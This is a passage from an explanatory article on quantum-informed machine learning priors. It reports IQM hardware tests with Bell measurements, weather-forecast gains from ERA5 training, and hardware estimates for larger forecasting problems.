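The separation doesn't cover the way the team used its circuit in April. It requires Bell measurements on two copies of a state, and the April version uses only ordinary measurements within the family of priors that Wang and colleagues define. The team could still apply Bell measurements to the April circuit's state.

There is no comparable gap for ordinary measurements. One set of single-copy shots records the Z result for every qubit, so the same shots can be used to estimate the expectation value of every string made only of Zs. With ten qubits, about 500 shots would be enough to estimate all 1,024 to within 0.2, with a failure probability of at most 0.1.

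#### Hardware and weather tests

For the new experiments, the team trained circuits on pairs of points in the ERA5 weather record and made Bell measurements on two IQM processors. They used Garnet for states of up to ten qubits and the 54-qubit Emerald for states of 12 to 16. Two copies of the largest state occupied 32 physical qubits. The median number of pairs stayed between about 100 and 1,600 and did not grow exponentially.

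At 16 qubits, Wang and colleagues compare the two-copy method with classical shadows, a standard one-copy method that would need about 1.1 billion copies. In simulation, that was about 1.3 million times as many as the two-copy method needed. This ratio is much larger than the proven gap because the number of copies needed for classical shadows grows as 3ⁿ, while the theorem's minimum grows as 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 at this size before constant factors. The allowed error of 0.2 is also generous. The team set it above a median noise level of 0.104, and noise hid the smaller values in a related test on the channel flow.

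The weather forecasts used emulated circuits. The models predicted the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, roughly the middle of the atmosphere by mass. They trained on data from 1979 to 2015 and were tested on 2016 and 2017. Adding the Q-Prior raised the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal by 10 to 39 per cent at lead times of two to ten days. At ten days, the correlation rose from 0.082 to 0.114. Forecasters often treat 0.6 as the minimum for a useful forecast, so the ten-day predictions were still not usable, and the main benefit at that range was a more realistic pattern.

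The proven separation didn't produce the gain, because the forecasting model used only a covariance, which ordinary measurements can supply. The team also tried a more detailed target, the full joint distribution of two places, in a smaller test with one training run per version. The six-day correlation was 0.3177 without a statistical target, 0.3255 with the covariance and 0.3294 with the joint distribution. For channel flow, adding relationships among four, six and eight places changed the accuracy of one-step predictions from 93.4 per cent to 93.6 ± 1.0 per cent.

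These results weaken the practical case for a large quantum memory, at least with the current predictor. Wang and colleagues suggest that extreme events may depend more on high-order statistics. They also leave open whether anyone can prove that a Q-Prior improves forecasts. For classical data, they think such a proof would need to directly link the quantities in the separation to long-term stability.

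### What larger problems would require

The team has given several estimates of the hardware that larger problems would need:

| Target | Qubits | Circuit layers | Two-qubit gate fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 1,024 × 1,024 points | 30–50 | 50–100 | Above 99.9% |
| Near-term use of QIML | About 50 | Fewer than 20 | Not given |
| Bell measurements on two or three weather locations | 20–30 | Not given | About 99.9% |

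In the IQM article, Wang also said that weather forecasting "may only need 30 to 50 high-fidelity qubits". The estimate for the large grid starts from 20 qubits, which have about a million (2²⁰) possible bit strings, one for each grid point. Wang and colleagues then add qubits for other features of the flow.

That calculation makes sense if each string stands for a place. If each string stands for a velocity instead, a finer grid doesn't require more qubits, because a histogram of velocities can have the same number of bins on any grid. The number of qubits then depends on how many places the Q-Prior describes together. With 32 velocity bins, each place takes five qubits, so 50 qubits could describe ten places. Bell measurements would double the total to 100.

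Gate errors would limit even the shallower circuits. A 20-layer circuit on a row of 50 qubits would need 980 CZ gates. At Garnet's median fidelity of 99.29 per cent, only about one run in 1,100 would avoid a CZ error. With a fidelity of 99.9 per cent, about 38 per cent of runs would. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that a small, accurate processor is more useful for QIML than a larger, noisier one.

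Reading the result would remain a problem even with better gates. A 50-qubit circuit can output about 10¹⁵ different strings, so 20,000 shots would almost never produce the same string twice if the distribution were broad. The predictor could no longer compare full histograms, as it did in April, and would have to use selected averages. To show a computational advantage, the team would need averages that improve the forecast, that a quantum processor can measure accurately, and that no classical method can obtain from the circuit's angles or the original data with similar computing resources.
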